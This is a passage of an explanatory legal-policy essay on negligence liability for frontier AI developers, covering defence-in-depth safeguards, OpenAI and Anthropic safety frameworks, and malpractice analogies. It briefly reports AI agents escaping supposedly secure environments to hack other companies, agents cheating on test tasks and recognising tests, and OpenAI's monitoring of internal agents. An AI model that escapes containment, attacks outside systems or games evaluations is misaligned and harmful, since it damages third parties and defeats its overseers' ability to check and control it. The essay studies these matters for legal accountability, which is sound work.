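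Because each safeguard can fail, many experts recommend using several at once, an approach called defence in depth. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, then add one filter for requests and another for answers. If each of the three layers misses one dangerous request in ten, and their failures are independent, only one in a thousand gets through. If all three miss the same requests, for example because the same rewording defeats them all, one in ten gets through. Experts who agree that a careful developer uses layers could therefore still disagree by a factor of a hundred about how much the layers help, unless someone had tested them together.

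Safeguards have also failed outside experiments. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents reached the internet from internal environments that were supposed to be secure and hacked into other companies, according to Hiscott and colleagues. After one of these incidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" (IBTimes UK, *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls*, 2026). The failures show that those barriers were too weak for those agents, but not how often similar barriers hold. Successful containment rarely makes the news, and Bengio and colleagues found too little incident reporting to judge how well current practices reduce risk.

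Other evidence is more useful to victims. Casper and colleagues concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. If an expert could show that existing methods would have prevented the incident before the court, that would support both breach and causation. The general conclusion isn't enough, because it covers many incidents but not all, and the one before the court may be one that nobody knew how to prevent.

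How much experts know also depends on the harm. For sexual abuse images, Casper and colleagues describe the science as comparatively mature, and say the main challenges are standardising safeguards, getting them adopted and making them hard to remove. Developers can filter abuse material out of the training data, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this kind of filtering stopped models from learning to produce it. An expert could therefore testify much more confidently about a missing filter than about a missing defence against sabotage by the model itself. However, some of the experts Uuk and colleagues surveyed thought that filtering data was laborious and could make a model less capable overall.

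The table below applies the three questions to six safeguards. "Agreement" means an expert could point to a survey or a joint statement by many specialists. "Opinion" means the expert would have to rely on their own reasoning, experience or experiments.

| Safeguard | Should developers use it? | How much is enough? | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Agreement (98 percent in 2023) | Opinion on the amount; some agreement on what a test report should record | Agreement that tests can miss dangers; opinion on how often |
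| Third-party audits before release | Agreement (98 percent in 2023) | Opinion | Majorities expect audits to help; opinion on the size of the effect |
| Monitoring and filtering customers' use | Agreement (98 percent for monitoring in 2023) | Opinion | Agreement that determined users can sometimes get through; opinion on how many are stopped |
| Monitoring internal agents | Growing agreement, from weaker support in 2023 | Opinion | Opinion |
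| Securing model weights | Agreement on the principle | Opinion on what level of security was due by a given date | Opinion; mixed ratings in the survey by Uuk and colleagues |
| Removing sexual abuse material from training data | Agreement | Opinion | Closest to agreement, with support from experiments |

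## Do developers' safety frameworks show an industry standard?

Developers' safety frameworks show an industry standard for procedure, but not for how strong safeguards should be. Most large developers have promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to add safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. But they set different thresholds, describe the safeguards loosely and can rewrite both. An expert could use the frameworks against a developer that had no such process or ignored its own. The frameworks would help less if victims argued that a developer that scanned one request in ten should have scanned them all.

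### What the frameworks share

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and a company first tried one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (now SpaceX's AI division).

In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes the common structure of developers' safety frameworks. A company identifies the main risks, sets capability thresholds for them, tests whether a model has reached one, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm. Every member of the association names advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. An expert could therefore testify that a frontier developer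 ignored a common industry practice if it never assessed its model's hacking ability.

The agreement is weaker evidence that the practice is right, because the companies borrowed from one another. In its footnotes, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) credits Meta with helping to shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing risks, and notes that OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. If the twelve developers had reached the same structure independently, a court could give their agreement more weight, as Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper* with the tug masters who took shelter. Because they adapted one idea, their agreement mainly shows that the idea is practical.

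### Rules on cyberattack at OpenAI and Anthropic

The frameworks differ more on when a model becomes dangerous and what the developer must do then. Cyberattacks are a useful risk to compare because agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies in 2026.

OpenAI has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks on cyberattacks, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI must then secure the model, guard against misuse before outsiders can use it, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A model reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction.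 OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Before releasing a model at either level, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase about as open-ended as "reasonable care". A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the rules on safeguards state no level of assurance and so commit the company to little. OpenAI does promise to choose a measure of effectiveness and a minimum result for each safeguard. Those figures would give an expert something definite to examine, but the company picks them case by case.

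The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research, but not for cyberattack. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and uses to assess models' capabilities in tiers. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Anthropic also guarded against misuse by sorting cyber requests to its Fable 5 model into four groups, from prohibited to benign, to decide which to allow, monitor or block.

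| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for cyberattack | "High" and "Critical" | None in the voluntary policy; tiers in the compliance framework |
| Safeguards | Security and misuse controls at High, plus controls on the model's own behaviour before large-scale internal use; stronger ones at Critical | Filters that allow, monitor or block requests, depending on the type of use |
| When work must stop | At Critical, until the company has specified adequate safeguards | No rule for cyberattack in the voluntary policy |
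| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| If rivals do less | The company may lower its safeguards, on conditions | The company does not promise to meet its own industry-wide recommendations alone |

Insiders make the decision at both companies. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its main procedures. An expert could use such a review to show that Anthropic had skipped a step, but not that its safeguards were too weak. (A later section covers the White House accord, under which several developers promised to hire outside auditors.)

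The frameworks also cover much larger harms than most lawsuits will. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's voluntary policy concerns risks such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The worm in the invented case did $10 billion of damage, far less than either policy describes. A developer could have correctly judged that its model posed no risk of severe harm in this sense and still have been careless about the worm.

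OpenAI (2026) published its own separate document for legal requirements, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May. OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep one document for their legal duties and another for their broader safety policy. SB 53's duty to follow a published framework presumably applies to the legal document, but a victim could still offer the broader policy as evidence of what the company thought wise. An expert for the victims would quote Anthropic's statement that its voluntary policy reflects "what we believe best practices should be", even where they go beyond the law.

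### What the companies do in practice

OpenAI had to apply its rule on Critical models in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but continued some work that did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical. The company released the model two days later with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) outlines.

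Whether OpenAI followed its own framework depends partly on what counts as having "specified" adequate safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, still described the update as something OpenAI would do. OpenAI could answer that the controls it announced that month were the missing specification, and that expecting to update a document is not a promise. A plaintiff could reply that a halt means little if the company can write the standard while work on the model continues. An AI safety expert has no special authority to settle this dispute, because it is about what a sentence means.

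OpenAI's account of its new monitoring would be more useful to an expert. Before the summer, the company focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its main training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its earlier Sol model uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evaluations. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

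The expert surveys contain no figures like these. The 20 percent is an estimate of the burden in the Hand formula. But OpenAI introduced the system after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs can't use a precaution that a defendant took after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent, though they may use it to show that the precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes this. The rule generally doesn't protect other companies, so a plaintiff suing one of OpenAI's rivals over an attack in 2027 could cite OpenAI's system to show what a developer can afford.

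A company's practice in one part of its business can also be used to judge its practice in another. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI tested its safeguards after the July attack and concluded that those on its public products at the time would have prevented it. If so, the company already had effective precautions but had not applied them to the agents involved. OpenAI would have to explain the difference, though the difference alone doesn't prove carelessness, because research can require fewer restrictions.

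Outsiders can also measure how finished models behave, for instance by counting how often an agent cheats on test tasks. But a model's behaviour is only indirect evidence of its developer's care. If one company's agent cheats more often than another's, the company may have taken less trouble to prevent cheating, but the models may also differ in size, training or ability. A careful developer might know that its agent cheats and confine it so that the cheating does no harm. A good score doesn't prove that a developer was careful either, because the model may have recognised the test.

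The cheating rate is better evidence of what a developer should have foreseen. A company that knows its agent cheats in half of its test runs should expect that the agent may break a customer's rules. An expert would still have to say what a careful company would have done about it.

### When a company breaks its own policy

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force through existing tort law". They reason that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not merely common practice. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework could therefore matter in court even though no regulation requires it. They add that many developers disclose too little about their safety measures, tests and governance for outsiders to check their claims or establish liability.

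"Legal force" is too strong a term for the effect of published standards. Kierans and colleagues also use a more cautious phrase, "potential legal weight", which fits the cases better. They rely on the case of the tugs without radios, but it doesn't show that a court will enforce a standard just because someone has published it. In the cases that Hurwitz and Lu surveyed, breaking a published standard was rarely enough for liability. The secrecy that Kierans and colleagues complain about makes it hard to say how far developers fall short of the voluntary standards. But a plaintiff could demand internal records before trial, so an expert witness might learn much more than any outside researcher.

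Courts treat a company's own policies much as they treat industry standards. Jurors may consider that a company broke its policy, but the policy does not set the standard of care. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped on a puddle in a store relied on the company's manual, which told employees how to deal with spills. The trial judge told jurors that breaking those rules tended to show what Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires and that the law should not discourage this.

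How much a broken promise matters therefore depends on what the promise was for. Anthropic (2026) admitted several lapses in an October 2024 entry in the public history of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

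Few experts would call a three-day delay negligent, and connecting the delay to an injury would be difficult. The missing techniques could matter more, because without them a developer might underestimate what its model can do. An expert could cite Casper and colleagues' list to argue that Anthropic's tests fell short of good practice in the field as well as its own policy, though the list dates from 2026.

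In response, Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. This may well have improved the tests, but a company that expects plaintiffs to quote its promises also has a legal reason to make fewer or vaguer ones.

### Whether liability discourages companies from looking

The same incentive affects research into risks. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, argues that the threat of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new and poorly understood dangers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he finds this especially worrying because society relies heavily on developers to discover those dangers. Some specialists at the 2023 workshop on best practices had raised a similar concern.

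The worm case shows how the incentive could work. Suppose the developer never studies the risk and installs no monitoring. The chance of an attack is 1.2 percent, and the victims, who would have little evidence of carelessness, would have a 30 percent chance of winning. The developer's expected liability is

0.012 × 0.3 × $10 billion = $36 million.

If it studies the risk and spends $20 million on monitoring, the chance of an attack falls to 0.2 percent. But its own study now lists the weaknesses that monitoring leaves open, and the victims' chance of winning rises to 80 percent. The expected liability is

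0.002 × 0.8 × $10 billion = $16 million.

With the cost of monitoring, the total is again $36 million. The developer would prevent $100 million of expected damage but gain nothing. If the study cost anything, the developer would lose money.

Courts can change this result by treating a failure to investigate as careless. If failing to study the risk raised the victims' chance of winning to 60 percent, the developer's expected liability would be $72 million, twice the cost of studying the risk and monitoring. Experts could help courts do this, because almost all the specialists in the 2023 survey agreed that developers should test for dangerous capabilities. This approach works better for tests that everyone expects than for dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which are the ones that concern Ramakrishnan most.

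Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of governance can reduce liability for nuclear operators. They also point to aviation, where software makers must document their work throughout development.

These examples are less reassuring for frontier AI because the industries differ. Aviation authorities require the documents, so a software maker can't protect itself by not writing them. American nuclear operators have a legal cap on their liability for radiation damage, which limits how much a damaging document can cost them. Frontier developers have much more freedom to decide what to study, and no comparable cap. The examples therefore fit at least as well with Ramakrishnan's conclusion that government bodies or neutral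 outside experts should have the power to make sure developers investigate risks properly, however the findings might be used in a later lawsuit.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence, which he considers the best basis for liability in this field. He proposes that courts let a case go to the jury without further evidence of breach if a model has done something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong. Victims would then depend less on the developer's internal studies, so developers would have less reason to avoid doing them. Victims would also have less need for expert testimony about missing safeguards, at least when an agent hacked into a company by itself.

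### Custom among a few rivals

When a few companies are racing, a common practice may reflect the precautions each thinks it can take while its competitors keep going, rather than what they have learned about a danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

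Anthropic gave up that unconditional commitment in February 2026. It explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay work on a model that could automate AI research if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own fall short. It says it may also pause in other circumstances. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other developers already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve.

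OpenAI has a narrower clause, which lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

A developer could cite such clauses, and its rivals' conduct, to argue that stricter safeguards would have achieved little. The developer's expert in the worm case argued this, saying that a determined criminal would have moved to another company's model. The argument may be true of each company separately and still lead to a bad result. Suppose three developers offer equally capable models, and monitoring would cost each of them $20 million. If only one installs it, criminals switch to another model, and the monitoring prevents about $1 million of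 expected damage. If all three install it, they prevent $100 million of expected damage at a total cost of $60 million.

A court that judged each developer by what its rivals were doing would excuse all three. Once two of them have monitoring, though, criminals can switch only to the third developer's model, so monitoring that model is worth almost the full $100 million. Comparing developers is therefore a good way to identify one that has fallen behind, but it can't reveal a precaution the whole industry has wrongly skipped.

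The reason for a change in custom also matters. Anthropic abandoned its earlier commitment for competitive reasons, not because research had shown that the safeguards were unnecessary. If other companies weakened their commitments for the same reasons, an expert could properly tell a jury that the industry had changed its practice without learning anything new about the danger.

A safeguard is more persuasive when one company adopts it despite competitive pressure. OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid a monitoring system that adds a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers, so its decision to adopt the system is some evidence that the system is worth having. Anthropic has accepted a version of this reasoning. Its policy promises a "significant effort" to match a rival's safeguard if there is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it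 at similar or lower cost. The policy does not promise to delay a model while Anthropic makes that effort.

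## Is medical malpractice a good model?

Medical malpractice is a good model for how courts can use experts in a technical field, but a poor one for letting frontier developers set their own legal standard. Traditionally, a doctor who follows the accepted practice of the profession is not negligent, a privilege that tug owners and carmakers lack. Developers would benefit greatly from the same rule, but they lack most of the features that courts have used to justify it. American medicine is also moving away from the rule.

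### How the customary-care standard works

Under the customary-care standard, jurors decide whether a doctor departed from the profession's accepted practice, but they may not find the practice itself careless. *AI Malpractice* (Choi 2024) identifies this as the main difference from ordinary negligence, where custom is only evidence of what care is reasonable.

Patients outside California also normally need an expert, because jurors don't know what doctors usually do. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) describes New Jersey's model jury charge, which warns jurors not to guess at the standard. In many states, a patient can't bring a claim without a certificate signed by a member of the profession. In AI, an error as obvious as a sponge left in a patient might be leaving a dangerous model's weights on a public server with no password.

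The standard also protects a doctor who follows a recognised school of thought, even if most other doctors would have treated the patient differently. In *Graham v. Alcoa Steamship Co.* (1953), a federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law upheld the dismissal of a case because the experts disagreed about the best treatment. It refused to let jurors decide "a medical question upon which the doctors are divided". The ruling's reasoning is close to the argument that no court can find a breach until experts agree, but it depends on a privilege that most defendants don't have.

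According to *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024), courts have given two main reasons for letting doctors set their own standard of care: jurors can't easily judge medical methods, and doctors can be trusted to put patients ahead of profit. In 1985 the Arizona Supreme Court relied on the second reason to explain why doctors may set their own standard but automotive engineers may not. Frontier AI developers sell products in a competitive market, so by this reasoning they may not set their own standard either.

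Choi rejects trust as a condition. He argues that courts created the rule when medicine had little prestige and doctors were fighting among themselves. Some patients die no matter how good the treatment is, and jurors too easily blame the doctor. Peters gives a different history, in which American courts held doctors to the ordinary standard at the start of the twentieth century and the privilege grew with doctors' social status. If Choi is right, developers could qualify without being trusted, as long as their work is uncertain enough.

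### Cases that limit deference

The best-known American case against deference to professional custom is *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Two ophthalmologists did not test a patient for glaucoma until she was 32, by which time she had lost most of her sight. Their profession did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. Washington's Supreme Court held the doctors negligent anyway. In its opinion, available on Justia, the court described the pressure test as harmless and relatively inexpensive, with "no judgment factor involved", and quoted *The T.J. Hooper*.

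Whether the Hand formula supports the court depends on the cost of false positives. Suppose the test cost $10, blindness was a loss of $1 million, and early detection always saved a patient's sight. Testing would then be worth $1 million ÷ 25,000, or $40 a patient, which is more than the test cost. But if the test also wrongly suggested glaucoma in 2 percent of healthy patients, and each of them needed $2,000 of further examination and treatment, that would add another $40 a patient. Testing would then cost $50 a patient, more than it was worth.

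Specialists may know about a precaution's drawbacks when a judge doesn't, which is the best argument for deferring to them. A monitoring system that flags harmless requests, for example, has drawbacks that a judge could miss. However, an expert can explain false alarms to a jury, so judges' lack of knowledge is a better reason to require expert testimony than to treat customary practice as conclusive.

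Washington's legislature responded to *Helling* with a statute on the standard of care, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979, on Justia) that the *Helling* rule had survived. In *Harris v. Groth*, according to LexPlug, the court later read the phrase "reasonably prudent" in another statute as adopting the principle. Few courts elsewhere have gone as far, and the American Law Institute's commentary calls *Helling* "anomalous".

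English judges at first deferred more to doctors. In *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor had given without relaxant drugs. Doctors disagreed about whether to use these drugs. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men". The jury found for the hospital.

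The House of Lords qualified that rule in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor had failed to come to a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, who later suffered brain damage. The hospital argued that she could properly have decided not to insert a breathing tube even if she had come, and the experts were divided on this. The Lords found for the hospital, but said that a judge may reject a body of professional opinion that cannot be shown to be "reasonable or responsible" (quoted in isurv, *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*). The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a logical conclusion.

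The Lords expected that judges would rarely reject expert opinion, but the qualification would still matter for AI. A developer that did not monitor its agents could not win just by calling a witness from another company that also didn't. The witness would have to explain why a developer that had considered the danger might still choose not to monitor.

### From custom to competence

Many American states have moved away from custom too. By 2000, according to Peters, 12 jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine others had endorsed a "reasonable physician" standard. A majority of states now use similar language in their model jury instructions. Even in states that officially follow custom, judges often let experts testify that a doctor's care was unacceptable without showing what most doctors do. Experts seldom know this, and one physician-lawyer suggested that proving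 a medical custom would take a national survey.

An expert on frontier AI would have fewer practitioners to count, but would find it harder to see what they do.

In May 2024, members of the American Law Institute approved a restatement of medical malpractice law (*Torts*, 2024). It judges a doctor's conduct by what similar providers regard as competent in similar circumstances. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, describes this as a shift towards "a more patient-centered concept of reasonable medical care".

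The change lets a patient argue that a common practice is obsolete, and the commentary says that other doctors' equally deficient care should be no defence. But it is limited, because jurors must still ask what doctors consider competent, not what the jurors themselves consider sensible. Peters, who advised the drafters, suspects they avoided the phrase "reasonable physician" because it might let jurors invent medical standards. He thinks a "reasonable physician" test would differ little from the one they chose, since the patient needs an expert under either.

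An early draft presumed that customary medical practice set the standard of care. Patients' lawyers objected, and the drafters removed the presumption, though the commentary still describes prevailing practice as usually competent.

The restatement keeps the requirement for expert testimony, with exceptions for obvious errors and for doctors who admit a breach. It also lets a doctor use compliance with an official practice guideline as evidence of care, but doesn't let a patient use a violation to establish a breach. If courts applied that rule to AI, a developer could cite NIST's guidance in its defence, but its victims could not cite the same guidance against it. In ordinary negligence cases, both sides can use published standards.

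Nobody yet knows how much the restatement will change verdicts. When Healthcare Perspectives Blog discussed it in March 2025, no reported decision had examined it. The US Supreme Court has since cited it in *Chiles v. Salazar*, according to The ALI Adviser's *Torts*, but that case concerned free speech.

The evidence on juries gives some reason to let them look beyond customary practice when they judge a doctor's care. Peters reviewed decades of research and found that patients win only about half of the trials that independent medical experts think they should win, and 10 to 20 percent of those the experts consider weak. Doctors reviewing the same cases disagree with one another 25 to 30 percent of the time, which is more often than patients win weak cases. Jurors who can't choose between the experts tend to find for the doctor.

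Developers can't count on the same treatment. Peters attributes part of the pattern to public suspicion of patients who sue their doctors, but jurors may not be suspicious of a hospital that sues an AI company over a cyberattack.

### Choi's proposal and his doubts

In his essay on negligence, Choi gave reasons why customary care might suit AI better than reasonable care. Practices are changing quickly, and developers and their products differ too much for a single standard. Deferring to custom would leave room for several approaches to develop. It would also have AI experts testify publicly about the industry's customs, which nobody can now learn from company policies alone.

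His article *AI Malpractice*, published earlier in the same year, is more doubtful. In it, Choi argues that an occupation should get the customary-care standard when it meets three conditions:

- Its practitioners have to rely heavily on judgment, because the science is uncertain.
- Bad outcomes are unavoidable even when the work is competent.
- Society needs the service despite those outcomes.

Choi thinks AI meets the condition on judgment less clearly than ordinary software does. Developers choose training data and settings partly by trial and error, but they make fewer such choices than software engineers do. They can also measure the results, for example by counting the model's mistakes on data held back from training.

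That kind of measurement helps most with accuracy and much less with safeguards against rare and deliberate misuse, where specialists still dispute what the tests measure. The case for deferring to judgment is therefore stronger for frontier safeguards than for the modelling work Choi mainly describes.

He accepts that even competent developers will sometimes cause harm. His main doubt is whether society needs their services enough. He compares AI in 2024 with aviation in 1938, when the American Law Institute classed flying as "ultrahazardous" because aircraft were dangerous, hard to control and not yet essential. He concludes that strict liability suits AI for now. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would have courts apply customary care to matters of judgment, and reasonable care wherever experts can agree on a baseline.

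As more people depend on AI, it will more easily meet the condition that society needs the service. But people can depend on AI without needing the newest model. A surgeon often can't postpone an operation without endangering the patient, whereas a developer can usually keep selling its previous model while it finishes testing the next. So even if AI became as essential as medicine, courts would have less reason to protect a hurried release than an emergency operation.

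Choi also questions whether a field should govern itself when many of its leaders say that it can't. Sharma (2025) proposes building the missing institutions and making AI engineering a true profession. She doubts that a new standard of care would by itself change developers' behaviour.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A state licenses doctors after years of broadly similar training, so a court can tell who belongs to the profession and what its members should know. AI safety has no licence and no common course of study. Choi considers neither essential, since medical education and ethics were still taking shape when courts first applied the malpractice rule. He may be right, but a court that defers to "the profession" still has to decide who is in it. Academics and nonprofit researchers might describe a stricter or looser standard than developers' employees would.

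The pool of expert witnesses would also be small. A patient can look for an expert among thousands of doctors who have never met the defendant, but someone suing a frontier developer might have to choose among its current or former employees and people who work for its rivals. If the law required a certificate from a member of the profession, some victims might never get to court.

The relationship between the parties differs even more. Mark Hall, one of the restatement's drafters, explains that a doctor takes on professional responsibilities by beginning to treat a patient. Outside that relationship, Hall writes in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery*, doctors are in "the zone of generic negligence law". A patient accepts some risk in return for treatment, but the owners of computers damaged by an AI-made worm may never have used the model or agreed to anything. Medical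 law itself therefore suggests judging their claims by the ordinary negligence standard.

Customers are more like patients, and treating AI developers as professionals could help them. Choi notes that professionals can't disclaim malpractice liability by contract, and that their clients can recover purely financial losses, which courts often refuse to compensate in other negligence cases. A business that lost money because its AI agent failed might therefore prefer to sue the developer as a professional, even if that meant accepting the industry's customs as the standard of care.

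A frontier developer also resembles a hospital more than a doctor. Its engineers may recommend a safeguard, but the company decides whether to pay for it. Hall writes that, under the restatement, medical institutions owe a "duty of reasonable care" in choosing their doctors and in any medical decisions they make or actively review. He acknowledges that the restatement is written mostly for one doctor treating one patient and deals only partly with care by teams. Missing AI safeguards, however, will often be failures of a whole organisation.

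Medicine has much better data on outcomes than frontier AI does. Doctors treat many similar patients and can see who recovers, so a custom may reflect long experience, though it doesn't always. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on thousands of women for decades, and Peters describes how cancer doctors' confidence in the operation delayed the trials that could have shown it was useless. Wisconsin's Supreme Court nevertheless upheld a decision stating that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

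Developers have many records of small failures, such as agents ignoring an instruction, and can often replay them with a different safeguard, but they have no comparable record of catastrophes. A custom for preventing catastrophes would therefore reflect the companies' forecasts and budgets, but little experience.

### Three of five developers

The small number of developers matters most when they disagree. Suppose there are five developers. A, B and C monitor the agents that work inside their companies, while D and E do not. One of D's agents breaks into another firm's network and does $2 billion of damage, and that firm sues D.

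Under a customary care standard, D would argue that it belongs to a respectable minority, since two companies out of five are hardly a fringe. An engineer from E could testify that sealed test environments make monitoring unnecessary. If the court accepted this as a genuine school of thought, D would win, even if jurors were convinced that monitoring would have been better.

In medicine, a minority school usually consists of many doctors who have each tried the treatment, but here it consists of the defendant, D, and one other company, E, which has its own reason to want D to win. The court would at least need to know whether D and E had a technical reason for not monitoring or were only saving money.

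Under reasonable care, the jury would treat A, B and C's practice as evidence that monitoring was practical, then compare its cost with the harm it would prevent. Suppose monitoring costs $30 million a year and cuts the annual probability of such an attack from 3 percent to 1 percent. It would prevent an expected 0.02 × $2 billion, or $40 million, in harm each year, so D was negligent. If it cuts the probability only to 2 percent, it would prevent $20 million, and D was not negligent even though most of the industry monitors.

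Under the restatement's test, a third question would be what developers regard as competent. Engineers at E might admit that their employer's lack of monitoring is poor practice. Surveys of AI experts are most useful for this test because they record what specialists think companies should do.

| Who monitors? | Customary care | Competence, as in the restatement | Reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
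| A, B and C | D wins if its approach counts as a respectable minority | D loses if developers regard going without monitoring as incompetent | D loses if monitoring was worth its cost |
| Everyone except D | D probably loses | D probably loses | The same calculation, with stronger evidence that monitoring was practical |
| Nobody | D wins | D can still lose, if developers admit that the whole industry falls short | D can still lose, if monitoring was worth its cost |

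Under customary care, E could destroy D's defence by starting to monitor, even if D's conduct and the danger stayed the same. If A, B and C all stopped monitoring to save money, D would be safe from liability. A single surgeon cannot change other surgeons' legal duties in this way, but with only five competing companies, each would have a large influence over the legal duties of its rivals.

### What anaesthesia did about disagreement

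Medical experts also disagree about individual cases, despite their licences and shared training. In *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review* (Posner, Caplan and Cheney, 1996), pairs of anaesthesiologists independently assessed the care in 103 malpractice claims. None of the 30 reviewers was working for either side. Both reviewers in a pair found the care appropriate in 27 percent of the claims and substandard in 35 percent. They disagreed on the other 38 percent.

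Some of that agreement was due to chance. The study's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.37 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In more than a third of these claims, each side could have found an honest expert to support it. Courts have decided malpractice cases for generations despite disagreement like this, so similar disagreement among AI experts would not make their evidence useless.

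*Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) found that reviewers agreed more than would be expected by chance. In the study, 42 anaesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports and judged whether the care was appropriate and whether better monitoring would have prevented the mishap. The probability of getting that much agreement by chance was below 1 in 10,000. This doesn't show that the reviewers agreed in most cases, so it is consistent with the 1996 result.

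Knowing the outcome affects experts' judgment as well as jurors'. In a trial summarised by PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, anaesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases in two versions that differed only in how badly the patient was hurt. They were about 30 percent more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe. An AI expert hired after a $10 billion attack could make the same mistake.

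Posner and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on the lack of explicit criteria. Anaesthesiologists had written some by then. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted monitoring standards in 1985, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists approved national ones in October 1986. The standards required, for instance, that a qualified person stay in the room throughout the anaesthetic and check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes.

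The rate of major anaesthesia accidents at the Harvard hospitals fell by more than two-thirds after the standards took effect. Eichhorn (1989), in *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring*, counted ten in 757,000 anaesthetics before the standards and one in 244,000 afterwards, all among relatively healthy patients.

With so few accidents, luck could explain the difference. The later period had 24 percent of the patients, so even if the standards had done nothing, there was about a 21 percent chance that at most one of the 11 accidents would fall in that period. Hospitals were also getting better equipment and training at the time.

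In 1993, Danish researchers reported a trial that randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have or not have a pulse oximeter, a device that measures oxygen in the blood. Doctors with the device noticed far more episodes of low oxygen, but deaths and serious complications did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trial was much too small to show whether the device prevents major accidents, because at Harvard's earlier accident rate, only about 0.3 would be expected among 20,802 patients.

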